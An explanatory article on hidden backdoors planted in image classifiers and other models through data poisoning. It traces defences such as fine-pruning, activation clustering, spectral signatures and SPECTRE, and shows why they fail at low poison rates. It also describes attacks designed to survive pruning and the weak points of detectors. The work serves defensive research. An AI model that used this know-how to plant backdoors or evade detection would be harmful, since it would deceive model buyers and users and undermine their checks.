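# Finding hidden backdoors in trained models by activations and input perturbation, and how detection fares at low poison rates

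## What a backdoor is and what detectors must decide

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or other feature chosen by an attacker. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding altered samples to it. An attacker who controls the training can also set the model's parameters directly. Many people pay a cloud provider to train their models, download trained models from a public repository or train on data scraped from the web, and each of these gives a stranger the chance to plant a backdoor.

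Researchers described the first backdoor attacks on neural networks in 2017 and the first countermeasures in 2018. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences. Two families of tests recur in this literature. One examines the model's neurons, starting with those that stay silent on clean data. The other disturbs the input and looks for predictions that stay unnaturally stable. Both depend on how a network stores a backdoor.

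### How a network learns a backdoor

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one probability for each class it knows; its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Between the pixels and the probabilities lie layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. Its output for a given input is its activation. For layer *i*,

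*a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ)

where *a*ᵢ holds the layer's activations, *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the weights and constants that training adjusts, and φ is the non-linear function. The common choice for φ, called ReLU, turns every negative number into zero, so a neuron can be completely silent. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call a neuron active when its output is above zero and dormant when it equals zero. Image networks group many of their neurons into channels, and all the neurons in a channel look for the same small pattern at different places in the image. The last layer computes the class probabilities from the activations just before it. Many detectors read those activations as the network's summary of the input.

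Training adjusts the weights so that predictions match the training labels as closely as possible on average. This goal does not distinguish a sensible cue from a planted one. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this in *BadNets* with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They added copies of training images with a bright mark in the bottom right corner, where ordinary digits are always dark, and changed the copies' labels. In one version, every marked digit received the label of the next digit, so a marked 3 was labeled 4. The easiest way for the network to fit these samples is to respond to the mark, and because the mark never occurs in ordinary images, this response does not reduce accuracy on them. The network misread 0.48% of clean test digits, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained network of the same design, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99%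 of marked digits.

The attack also works outside toy data. In a traffic-sign detector, a square the size of a Post-it note made the network classify over 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in that detector that became active only when the trigger was present, and this observation led to the dormant-neuron tests.

An ordinary accuracy test misses all this because its images contain no trigger. The small loss of accuracy that sometimes accompanies a backdoor is also a poor clue. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The backdoor worked on 91.7% of triggered images, while clean accuracy averaged 76.8%, against 77.9% without poisoning. Accuracy varied by about a point between training runs anyway, and a buyer has no unpoisoned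 version of the model for comparison. The problem also affects classifiers simpler than deep networks, such as logistic regression and random forests. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping labels at random visibly harmed these classifiers, but backdoor poisoning changed their accuracy on MNIST by at most 1.15 percentage points and succeeded on at least 96.7% of triggered inputs.

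### Three detection tasks

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean judging a model, an input or a training sample, and the person judging has access to different things in each case.

| Task | Question | What the defender usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level detection | Does this trained model contain a backdoor? | The weights, or in some methods the outputs alone; often a clean reference set |
| Input-level detection | Does this one input, arriving at run time, contain a trigger? | The running model's outputs, sometimes its activations or weights; often a clean reference set |
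| Sample-level detection | Which samples in this training set carry poison? | The training set and, as a rule, a model trained on it |

A clean reference set is a small set of samples that the defender trusts. Model-level detection suits someone who buys a finished model. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes this buyer as having the model and a few clean samples, but no training data, no example of the trigger and no other models known to be clean or backdoored for comparison. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) uses no samples. The defender feeds numbers into the classifier head, the model's final part, and reads the resulting class scores without seeing the weights.

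An input-level detector runs beside a deployed model and rejects suspicious inputs before the user receives a prediction, so it must be fast. Sample-level detection happens earlier and can be slower. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a ranking problem. The defender controls the training but doesn't know the trigger, the target class (the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive) or the amount of poison, and must score the training samples so that poisoned ones rank above clean ones.

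Good performance on one task is weak evidence of good performance on the others, partly because detection methods depend on what the defender can access. Two of the oldest sample-level methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, look for samples whose activations differ from those of the rest of their class. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) rules them out for the client of an outside trainer, because the client cannot be sure that the trainer used the data set it presents. Even if the training set is clean, somebody may have added a backdoor by changing the model's weights after training.

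The verdicts are also useful for different purposes. A buyer who correctly learns that a model contains a backdoor still does not know which inputs will set it off. A run-time filter may catch every triggered input but be useless for approving a model before purchase, when the buyer has only clean inputs to test it with. A backdoor can also be easy to detect in the input but hard to detect in the activations, or vice versa. Abad and colleagues give the example of WaNet, which triggers the backdoor by slightly warping the image. The warping is hard to spot in the pixels but leaves traces in the activations. Adap-Blend, which overlays a pattern on the image, is easier to spot in the pixels but hard to detect in the activations.

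### Measuring the attack and the detector

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's result. A detector's score is hard to interpret without the ASR, because missing a backdoor that rarely works matters little. Tamang excludes test images that already belong to the target class. On a balanced ten-class set, including them could give a model with no backdoor an ASR of up to 10%. Even with those images excluded, Tamang's unpoisoned CIFAR-10 models had an ASR of 3.9% because they misclassified some triggered images as the target class.

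A detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items it flags. The items are inputs, training samples or whole models, depending on the task. A detector performs at chance when the two rates are equal. For example, one that flags a random tenth of all items has a TPR and an FPR of 10% each. On entirely clean data, only the FPR is defined, because there are no poisoned items.

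Most detectors produce a score, and the defender flags whatever lies above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). The AUROC, the area under the curve that TPR and FPR trace as the threshold moves, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a random poisoned item scores above a random clean one. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance.

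A detector with a high AUROC can still flag many clean inputs. Huang and colleagues trained CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, on 2.3 million image-caption pairs. Against an attack that left the captions correct, one of their best detection scores reached an AUROC of 0.971. But catching 95% of the poisoned images meant also flagging 11% of the clean ones, roughly 260,000 images. This was acceptable for filtering training data, because discarding a tenth of the data barely changed the model's accuracy. A run-time filter that rejected a tenth of all legitimate inputs would be less acceptable.

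An AUROC well below 0.5 means that poisoned items tend to score *lower* than clean ones. Unlike a score at chance level, such a score still helps to distinguish the two groups, and reversing its direction changes an AUROC of *A* into 1 − *A*. This correction is routine in medical statistics, where *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* advises clinicians who see such a value to check whether they chose the wrong direction for the test. Clinicians can do this because they know which patients were ill. A defender who has no labelled poisoned samples cannot compute the AUROC, and so never finds out that the score is reversed.

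The defender also cannot assume that the same direction, high or low, will always indicate poison. Huang and colleagues tried a score called local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a sample's activations. Its AUROC was 0.993 with 0.01% of the data poisoned, 0.698 with 0.1%, and 0.003 with 1%, where reversing the score would have separated poisoned from clean samples almost perfectly. The right direction depended on the amount of poison, which the defender does not know. It can also depend on the trigger. Cognitive Distillation scores an image by the size of the smallest part that preserves the model's output, and Huang and colleagues reversed its usual direction to suit CLIP. On one network design, with 0.1% poison, the reversed score had an AUROC of 0.954 for a colour-filter trigger but 0.084 for a small patch.

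Flagging both extremes of the scale risks flagging more clean items, and it helps only if the poisoned scores are extreme. An AUROC of 0.3 may only mean that they sit somewhat below the middle. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, call their attack undetectable at a poison rate where the detector IBD-PSC had an AUROC of 0.27. Strictly, that value is a reversed signal, but the same detector scored 0.75 when the attack used more poison, so a defender who reversed the scale to fix the first case would have made detection fail in the second.

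### What a poison rate measures

The poison rate is the number of poisoned training samples divided by the total number of training samples. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that model-level detectors generally find more backdoors when this rate is higher, so papers quote it as a measure of difficulty. Detection also depends on two numbers that the poison rate alone does not give. Many sample-level detectors compare samples within a class, so they depend on the within-class share, which is the poisoned fraction of all samples that carry the target label. The absolute number of poisoned samples also matters, because the network needs enough examples to learn the trigger and a statistical test needs enough to detect it.

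Tamang gives the formula that connects the first two figures. Let *p* be the poison rate and *q* the share of the training set that belonged to the target class before the attack. The attacker takes samples from other classes, adds the trigger and relabels them. The target class grows from *q* to *q* + *p*, and *p* of that is poison, so the within-class share is

*p* / (*q* + *p*).

Tamang checked this on a set of chest radiographs where *q* was 25.8%. A poison rate of 10% should have poisoned 27.9% of the target class, and the actual share was 28.0%.

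When *q* is small, the within-class share can be many times the poison rate. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, divided equally among 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet-1K has about 1.3 million in 1,000 classes, and *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) gives the poison rate for 2,000 poisoned images there as 0.16%.

| Data set and poison rate | Poisoned images | Target class before the attack | Within-class share |
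|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.1% | 50 | 5,000 | 50 / 5,050, about 1% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.5% | 250 | 500 | 250 / 750, one third |
| ImageNet-1K, 0.16%, over 1,000 target classes | 2,000, or 2 per class | about 1,300 each | 2 / 1,302, about 0.15% |

All three rates are below 1%, but a detector that works class by class faces a small share of poisoned images in the first and third cases and a large share in the second. The ImageNet share also depends on how many classes the attacker targets. If all 2,000 images went into a single class, they would make up about 60% of it. A lower rate can also mean more poisoned images. Huang and colleagues planted a fully effective backdoor in CLIP by poisoning 0.01% of their 2.3 million pairs. That is a tenth of the CIFAR-10 rate in the table, but it amounts to about 230 images, compared with 50 for CIFAR-10.

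The formula changes for a clean-label attack, which leaves the labels of the altered samples correct. The target class does not grow, so the within-class share is *p*/*q*, and *p* cannot exceed *q*. On CIFAR-100, an attacker who alters every image of the target class reaches a poison rate of only 1%, as Abad and colleagues point out. Perhaps for this reason, some papers give the rate as a share of the target class instead of the whole training set. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) does this for clean-label attacks, so its rate of 0.5 would be 5% of a balanced ten-class set. In the same experiments, WaNet adds cover samples, which contain the trigger but keep their correct label. The stated rate excludes these samples, so at a rate of 50%, only 30% of the training images are free of the trigger.

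Abad and colleagues found that defence papers most often test poison rates of 1% and 5%, that only about one paper in twenty goes down to 0.5%, and that CIFAR-10 is the most common data set. On CIFAR-10, a 5% rate means 2,500 poisoned images, which make up a third of the target class. On CIFAR-100, a 0.5% rate produces the same share with 250 poisoned images.

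## Dormant neurons and the pruning defence, 2017–2018

### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

After showing that their attacks worked, Gu and colleagues looked for the backdoor inside the networks. In the handwritten-digit network, some channels in the first layer responded specifically to the bright mark in the corner. The traffic-sign network had no such channels. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because signs, and the stickers on them, appear in the photographs at many sizes and angles. No single small pattern matches them all, so the network may detect the sticker by combining simple features over several layers.

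They therefore examined the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network, comparing its average activations on clean images with those on triggered images. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in the layer.

A further experiment suggests that these neurons helped to cause the errors. Gu and colleagues retrained the network's final layers to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might, and left the convolutional layers unchanged. The same neurons still responded to the sticker. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of triggered ones, while a network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When Gu and colleagues amplified the three groups of neurons twentyfold, accuracy fell much more on triggered signs, to 45.1%, than on clean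 signs, to 68.3%.

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern by spare capacity. They argue that a network that learns a backdoor and still performs its ordinary task must have had more neurons than the task required, and that the backdoor uses some that ordinary inputs leave idle. Idle neurons are common. A year before the first backdoor attacks, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, ran 50,000 photographs through VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, and recorded how often each neuron's output was zero. They found 631 neurons that output zero more than 90% of the time. In the last convolutional layer, neurons output zero 93% of the time on average.

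Gu and colleagues suggested that a buyer might inspect the parts of a network that never become active during validation, but did not say what to look for. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a face-recognition and a speech-recognition network, and proposed removing the idle neurons without inspecting them.

### Pruning from the quietest neuron up

Their pruning defence requires the network's weights and a clean reference set. It has four steps:

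1. Run the clean samples through the network and record the activations in the last convolutional layer.
2. Average each neuron's activation over all the samples.
3. Remove the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and so on, measuring accuracy on clean data each time.
4. Stop when this accuracy falls below a limit set beforehand.

"Neuron" here means a whole channel. Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer because removing neurons there changes the network's behaviour more than removing them in earlier layers. The procedure takes little compute because the defender only has to run the network, not train it.

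The invented example below shows how pruning neurons affects the network. Each row shows the network after removing that row's neuron and all those in the rows above.

| Neuron removed | Average activation, clean inputs | Average activation, triggered inputs | Clean accuracy afterwards | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98% | 100% |
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 98% | 100% |
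| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98% | 100% |
| C | 0.02 | 2.60 | 98% | 55% |
| D | 0.03 | 3.10 | 98% | 2% |
| E | 0.40 | 0.40 | 96% | 2% |
| F | 0.90 | 0.90 | 91% | 1% |

Removing A and B changes nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activate them. Removing C and D disables the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy. E and F help classify clean inputs, so removing them starts to lower accuracy, and a defender who tolerates a loss of four points stops at F. Liu and colleagues observed roughly these three phases in their experiments.

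A real defender has no triggered inputs and can therefore fill in only the clean activations and the clean accuracy. Nothing stands out in those columns at C or D, so the defender cannot tell when the backdoor stopped working. The defender prunes until accuracy falls, hoping that every backdoor neuron was less active on clean inputs than the useful ones.

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on three attacks from 2017, including the traffic-sign attack by Gu and colleagues. A particular pair of sunglasses made the face-recognition network identify any wearer as one chosen person. A noise pattern made the speech network, which recognised spoken digits, classify each digit as the next one. A Post-it note made the traffic-sign network classify a sign as one of the other two types it could recognise.

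All three attacks used high poison rates. Liu and colleagues added the sunglasses to pictures of 180 of the 1,283 people in the face data (14%). They added 300 poisoned recordings to 3,000 clean ones (9%). For the traffic signs, they added a poisoned copy of every training image (50%). The results therefore provide little evidence about backdoors planted at poison rates below 1%.

Pruning until clean accuracy had dropped by about 4% reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. In each network the backdoor failed quite suddenly, but only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone. For the 256-channel layer in the speech and traffic-sign networks, that range equals about 174 to 210 channels. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point, which fits the idea of spare capacity. Pruning therefore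 located the backdoor only very roughly, somewhere among the quietest two thirds or more of the layer.

### Backdoors in active neurons

Liu and colleagues also found that a backdoor does not have to use dormant neurons. An attacker who expects pruning can produce a network in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. In their face network of this kind, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant for both kinds of input. Only about 3% of the neurons were active in the traffic-sign network, and about 15% in the speech network.

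Before pruning, these backdoors worked about as well as the ordinary ones, except that success on traffic signs was 90% instead of 99%. But pruning could no longer disable them without a large loss of clean accuracy. By the time it disabled the backdoor in the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, bringing the attack success rate down to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor. The traffic-sign backdoor kept working while accuracy on clean signs fell.

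A neuron that is active on clean inputs can still carry a backdoor. ReLU has no upper limit, so a trigger can make the neuron respond much more strongly than any clean input does. A trigger could also silence neurons that clean inputs normally activate. Recording activations on clean data reveals neither effect.

Later work showed that this overlap can arise even when the attacker is not trying to evade pruning. *Fine-Pruning* had tested only one set of training settings for each attack. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) varied ordinary settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and found a version of the sunglasses backdoor whose neurons also responded to clean faces. *NNoculation* (2020) reports several more backdoored networks in which clean and triggered inputs excited the same neurons. Pruning those neurons reduced clean accuracy so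 much that retraining could not restore it.

### Why retraining alone can fail

A defender with more computing power can also fine-tune the network, training it a little further on clean data. This took Liu and colleagues minutes, compared with days for training a large network from scratch. Because of how training adjusts weights, the backdoor is less likely to fade than one might expect from further training on only correctly labelled examples.

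Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the training error changes with that weight. Let *E* be the error, and let *w*ⱼₖ be the weight through which neuron *k* in one layer feeds neuron *j* in the next. If *z*ⱼ is neuron *j*'s total before the non-linear function, so that *a*ⱼ = φ(*z*ⱼ), the gradient is

∂*E*/∂*w*ⱼₖ = (∂*E*/∂*a*ⱼ) · φ′(*z*ⱼ) · *a*ₖ

where φ′ is the slope of φ. ReLU is flat for negative totals, so if *z*ⱼ is negative, the slope and the whole product are zero. The weights leading out of neuron *j* do not change either, because their gradients contain *a*ⱼ as a factor, and *a*ⱼ is also zero. If a neuron is silent on every clean sample, the error on those samples gives training no reason to change any of its weights. The backdoor stays as it was, ready for the next triggered input.

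Fine-pruning, the method Liu and colleagues recommend, prunes the network and then fine-tunes it. Pruning removes neurons that clean data does not activate, which fine-tuning cannot change. Any backdoor that survives must rely on neurons that clean data does activate, and fine-tuning can change those. Fine-tuning also recovers some of the accuracy lost in pruning. The table shows the attack success rate under each defence, for the original backdoors and for those that share neurons with clean inputs.

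| Network and backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, original | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, shared neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, original | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, shared neurons | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, original | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, shared neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and raised it on traffic signs. As the gradient argument predicts, the original speech and traffic-sign backdoors survived fine-tuning much better than fine-pruning. The other results fit the argument less well. Fine-tuning alone completely removed the original face backdoor, which should have been impossible if all its neurons were inactive on clean data, so they may have been slightly active. The shared-neuron speech backdoor still worked 52% of the time after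 fine-tuning, although clean data activated its neurons. Fine-tuning can change the weights of such neurons, but not always enough to remove the backdoor.

Liu and colleagues also compared the defences using a game in which the defender's payoff is clean accuracy minus the attack success rate. For the speech network, fine-pruning gave a higher payoff than fine-tuning against both backdoors. Fine-pruning scored 0.968 against the original backdoor and 0.986 against the shared-neuron one, while fine-tuning scored 0.555 and 0.468.

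The remaining success rates of 29% and 37% on traffic signs measure lost accuracy, because that attack had no single target class and any wrong answer on a triggered sign counted as a success. Liu and colleagues defined the rate as the relative loss of accuracy, 1 − *A*(triggered)/*A*(clean). After fine-pruning, the original network classified 87.3% of clean signs correctly, so a success rate of 28.8% means it still got about 62% of triggered signs right. A network without a backdoor would also score above zero, because a sticker makes any sign harder to read. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a yellow square lowered such a network's accuracy from 90% to 82%, which would count as a success rate of about 9%. Fine-pruning therefore weakened the traffic-sign backdoor considerably but did not eliminate it.

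Liu and colleagues did not claim that their defence was guaranteed to work, since an attacker might find weights from which ordinary fine-tuning settles into a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would make the network forget the backdoor, but at the extreme this amounts to retraining it from scratch. They also tested only convolutional networks with ReLU, and could not say whether the defence would work on other designs.

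### How fine-pruning has fared since

Fine-pruning did much worse in a wider test by Veldanda and Garg. They applied it to nine backdoored networks, some with several triggers, and it brought the attack success rate below 20% in only one. Afterwards, a sunglasses backdoor still worked 96% of the time and a Post-it backdoor on traffic signs 99.7%. Garg had helped develop fine-pruning, so a careless or unsympathetic implementation is unlikely to explain the poor results.

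Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, obtained better but still uneven results. They tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and gave the defender clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The average attack success rate was 96% without a defence, 39% after fine-tuning and 22% after fine-pruning. But against one clean-label attack, fine-pruning left a success rate of 79%, compared with 11% for fine-tuning alone. Their method, a modified form of fine-tuning that acts more strongly on neurons with large weights, reduced the average to 2.5%.

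The same study complicates the 2018 explanation that backdoors survive fine-tuning because their neurons are silent on clean data. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a network whose trigger was a picture blended into the whole image, and the attack success rate fell only from 98% to 82%. Gradients in the last convolutional layer were tiny for all neurons, with no significant difference between those most involved in the backdoor and the rest. If silent neurons were the reason, the backdoor neurons' gradients should have been much smaller. The network already classified clean data well, so fine-tuning had little error left to correct.

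*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments that used all the available clean data, which rules out a shortage of samples as the cause. Reducing the error on clean data did not move the weights out of the region where the backdoor works. *BAN* (2024) still gives the older explanation, that clean data does not activate the backdoor. Both explanations can be true, for different networks or for different neurons in the same network.

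In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) re-tested fine-pruning and found that it looked effective but had a hidden drawback. They planted the small-patch backdoor from *BadNets* at a poison rate of 10% and measured the effect of fine-pruning on each class separately.

| Data set | Attack success rate after fine-pruning | Change in overall clean accuracy | Largest loss in a single class |
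|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2.2% | 0.0 points | 1.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 3.7% | −0.6 points | 16.0 points |
| German traffic signs (43 classes) | 0.0% | +0.9 points | 10.7 points |

Overall accuracy hides such losses because it averages over classes. If one class out of 100 loses 16 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.16 points. The pruning defence is constrained only by a limit on the loss of overall accuracy, and this drop would barely count towards it. A buyer of a traffic-sign classifier could care more about one badly damaged class than about the average.

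The low attack success rates in the table also make the defence look somewhat better than it would in practice. Song and colleagues tried pruning levels from 10% to 95%, discarded those that left the attack success rate above 10%, and kept the most accurate of the remaining networks. A real defender cannot make this choice without knowing the trigger.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) report in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* that fine-tuning has generally outperformed pruning. They still see a use for pruning, because its results are easier to interpret and it degrades less when clean data is scarce. Their pruning method assumes that clean and backdoor behaviour share most of the network, and looks for a small set of parts that matter to only one of them. The original view was that a backdoor sits in neurons that nothing else uses.

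### Removal without a verdict

None of these procedures shows whether the network had a backdoor. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, distinguishes detecting a backdoor in a finished model from removing one, and classifies fine-pruning as removal.

Being able to prune much of a network without harm is no evidence of a backdoor. A buyer who applies the pruning defence sees the same pattern in clean and backdoored networks. Accuracy holds while the least active neurons are removed, and the procedure stops when useful neurons start to go. In 2016, Hu and colleagues used almost the same method to shrink clean networks. They removed the neurons in VGG-16 that were most often inactive, retrained the network and repeated this six times. The network lost more than half of its parameters, and the share of images for which the correct class was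 among its top five predictions rose from 88.4% to 89.8%.

Counting the dormant neurons does not help either. In the clean VGG-16, the average share of zero outputs ranged from 31% in one layer to 93% in another, so there is no normal level to compare a suspect network against. The count also depends on the reference set. Hu and colleagues used 50,000 images and note that using more images makes the measurement more accurate. With only a few dozen samples, a neuron that responds to a rare but legitimate feature may never fire, and will then look exactly like a backdoor neuron.

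The buyer also cannot check whether fine-pruning worked, since measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. In the studies above, the rate after fine-pruning ranged from 0% to more than 99%, and clean accuracy gave little indication of whether it was high or low.

A buyer could still fine-prune every outside model as a precaution, accepting the extra computation and some risk of lower accuracy on individual classes. But to decide whether to reject a model or confront its supplier, the buyer needs evidence that distinguishes backdoored networks from clean ones. Researchers developed neuron scores from 2019 onwards to provide this evidence.

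## Telling poisoned samples apart by their activations, from 2018

A defender who trains a network instead of buying it can also compare the activations of training samples that share a label. Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign and relabels it as a speed limit. The network predicts "speed limit" for both this sign and a genuine speed-limit sign, but for the poisoned one it relies on the features of a stop sign and a sticker. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both published in November 2018, look for this difference, and researchers still use them as standard baselines. Both methods assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples form distinct groups in a model's activations.

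### Splitting each class in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, train a network on the suspect data, run every training sample through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer. They then take each label in turn:

1. Reduce each sample's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent signals in the data.
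2. Divide the samples into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres so that samples lie as close as possible to the nearer one.
3. Decide whether one of the clusters is poison.

The third step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding whether a class was poisoned. The simplest compares the sizes of the two clusters. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70/30, while a class with 15% poisoned samples split 85/15. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so no threshold separated them perfectly.

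The most reliable way to check a suspicious cluster was to retrain the network without it, then classify the cluster's samples with the new network. Clean samples mostly got their own label back, while poisoned samples mostly got the label of the class they came from. The ratio of samples that kept their label to samples assigned to the source class was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. This method requires an extra round of training for each suspicious cluster.

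On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of samples correctly. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so training the network brings out the difference. Clustering activations was also perfect on traffic signs and on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text. The method still worked when a class contained natural subgroups. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, accuracy stayed at 99.9%. They suggest that the network did not need to distinguish a 7 from an 8 once both had the same label, but still had to distinguish the poisoned samples' original class from the target class.

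In all these tests, however, poisoned samples made up roughly a tenth to a third of the target class. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor when that share was 10% or less.

### Scoring samples along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, rank the samples of a class instead of dividing them. Let *R*(*x*ᵢ) be the activations of sample *i* in a late layer, and *R̄* their average over all samples with the same label. Subtracting *R̄* from every sample's activations gives a matrix with one row per sample. Its top right singular vector, *v*, is the direction in which the samples are most spread out. Each sample's score is

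τᵢ = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄*) · *v*)²

which is its squared distance from the class average, measured along *v* only. A group of poisoned samples far from the rest stretches the class in their direction, so *v* should point towards them and they should score highest. In one test, adding mislabelled planes to the class of birds raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along *v*, from 1,194 to 1,613.

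The defender removes the highest-scoring samples and retrains. To do this, the defender must first guess the largest number of poisoned samples an attacker could have added. The procedure doesn't identify the target class, so the defender removes one and a half times that number from every class. If the guess is 250 images on CIFAR-10, the defender discards 375 images per class, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

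Tran and colleagues tested 250 poisoned images, about 0.5% of the training set and just under 5% of the images in the target class. In 13 of 18 trials, one round of removal left at most one poisoned image. The worst trial left 57, but retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. Spectral signatures can therefore work at a poison rate below 1%. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models trained on program code, where every attack tested reached a 100% success rate, even at a 1% poison rate.

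### Why a small share of poison is hard to see

Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which their score separates the two groups. Let *s* be the within-class share of poison, *d* the distance between the average activations of poisoned and clean samples, and σ² a limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Separation is guaranteed if

*d*² ≥ 6σ² / *s*.

The guarantee requires the poisoned and clean groups to lie 7.7σ apart when 10% of the samples are poisoned, and 24.5σ apart when 1% are. The method often works at smaller distances, but detection is still harder when the poisoned share is small.

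A made-up class with only two activations illustrates this. The clean samples centre on (0, 0). Their first activation has a large variance of 9, for natural reasons, and their second has a variance of only 1. The poisoned samples have the same variances but centre on (0, 10). The gap would be obvious on a plot, since it is ten times the standard deviation of the second activation within each group. Across the whole class, the first activation still has a variance of 9, and the second has a variance of 1 + 100*s*(1 − *s*). The vector *v* points along the activation with the larger variance.

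| Within-class share | Variance, first activation | Variance, second activation | *v* points along | Average score, poisoned | Average score, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 17 | second | 65 | 5 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 | second | 82 | 2 |
| 5% | 9 | 5.75 | first | 9 | 9 |
| 1% | 9 | 1.99 | first | 9 | 9 |

Suppose a poisoned sample lies at (3, 10) and a clean one at (6, 0). When 10% of the class is poisoned, the class average is (0, 1), and the poisoned sample scores 81 while the clean one scores 1. At 5%, *v* has turned towards the natural variation, and the poisoned sample scores 9 while the clean one scores 36. The defender now removes the clean sample and keeps the poisoned one, although neither has moved. In real data, the poison is rarely exactly perpendicular to the natural variation, so even a few poisoned samples tilt *v* slightly.

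Clustering has the same weakness. K-means is designed to find the split that most reduces the average squared distance between samples and their centres. Separating the poison reduces it by 100*s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the poisoned share of the class. That is 9 at a share of 10% but 4.75 at 5%. If the first activation follows a bell curve, cutting the class in half along it reduces the average by about 5.7 whatever the share. At 5%, k-means therefore divides the class by its natural variation and scatters the poison over both halves. ICA usually puts all its signals on the same scale, which helps, but at a share of 1% the natural split still gives the larger reduction, 0.64 compared with 0.50.

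### SPECTRE and the scale of natural variation

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found this failure in practice on CIFAR-10, using a single altered pixel as the trigger. With 125 poisoned images, a poison rate of 0.25%, the attack succeeded on 63% of triggered images. Spectral signatures removed the backdoor completely when there were 512 or more poisoned images, but failed between about 64 and 256. In that range the method discarded clean images, and the retrained network followed the trigger more often than a network trained without the defence. Tran and colleagues had mostly succeeded with 250 poisoned images, so the limit probably depends on the trigger and the network.

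SPECTRE fixes this by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. In the example above, whitening divides the first activation by 3, which makes both natural variances 1. A poison share of only 1% then raises the variance along the second activation to 1.99, which is enough to turn *v* towards the poison. Poisoned samples now score 99 on average and clean ones 1.

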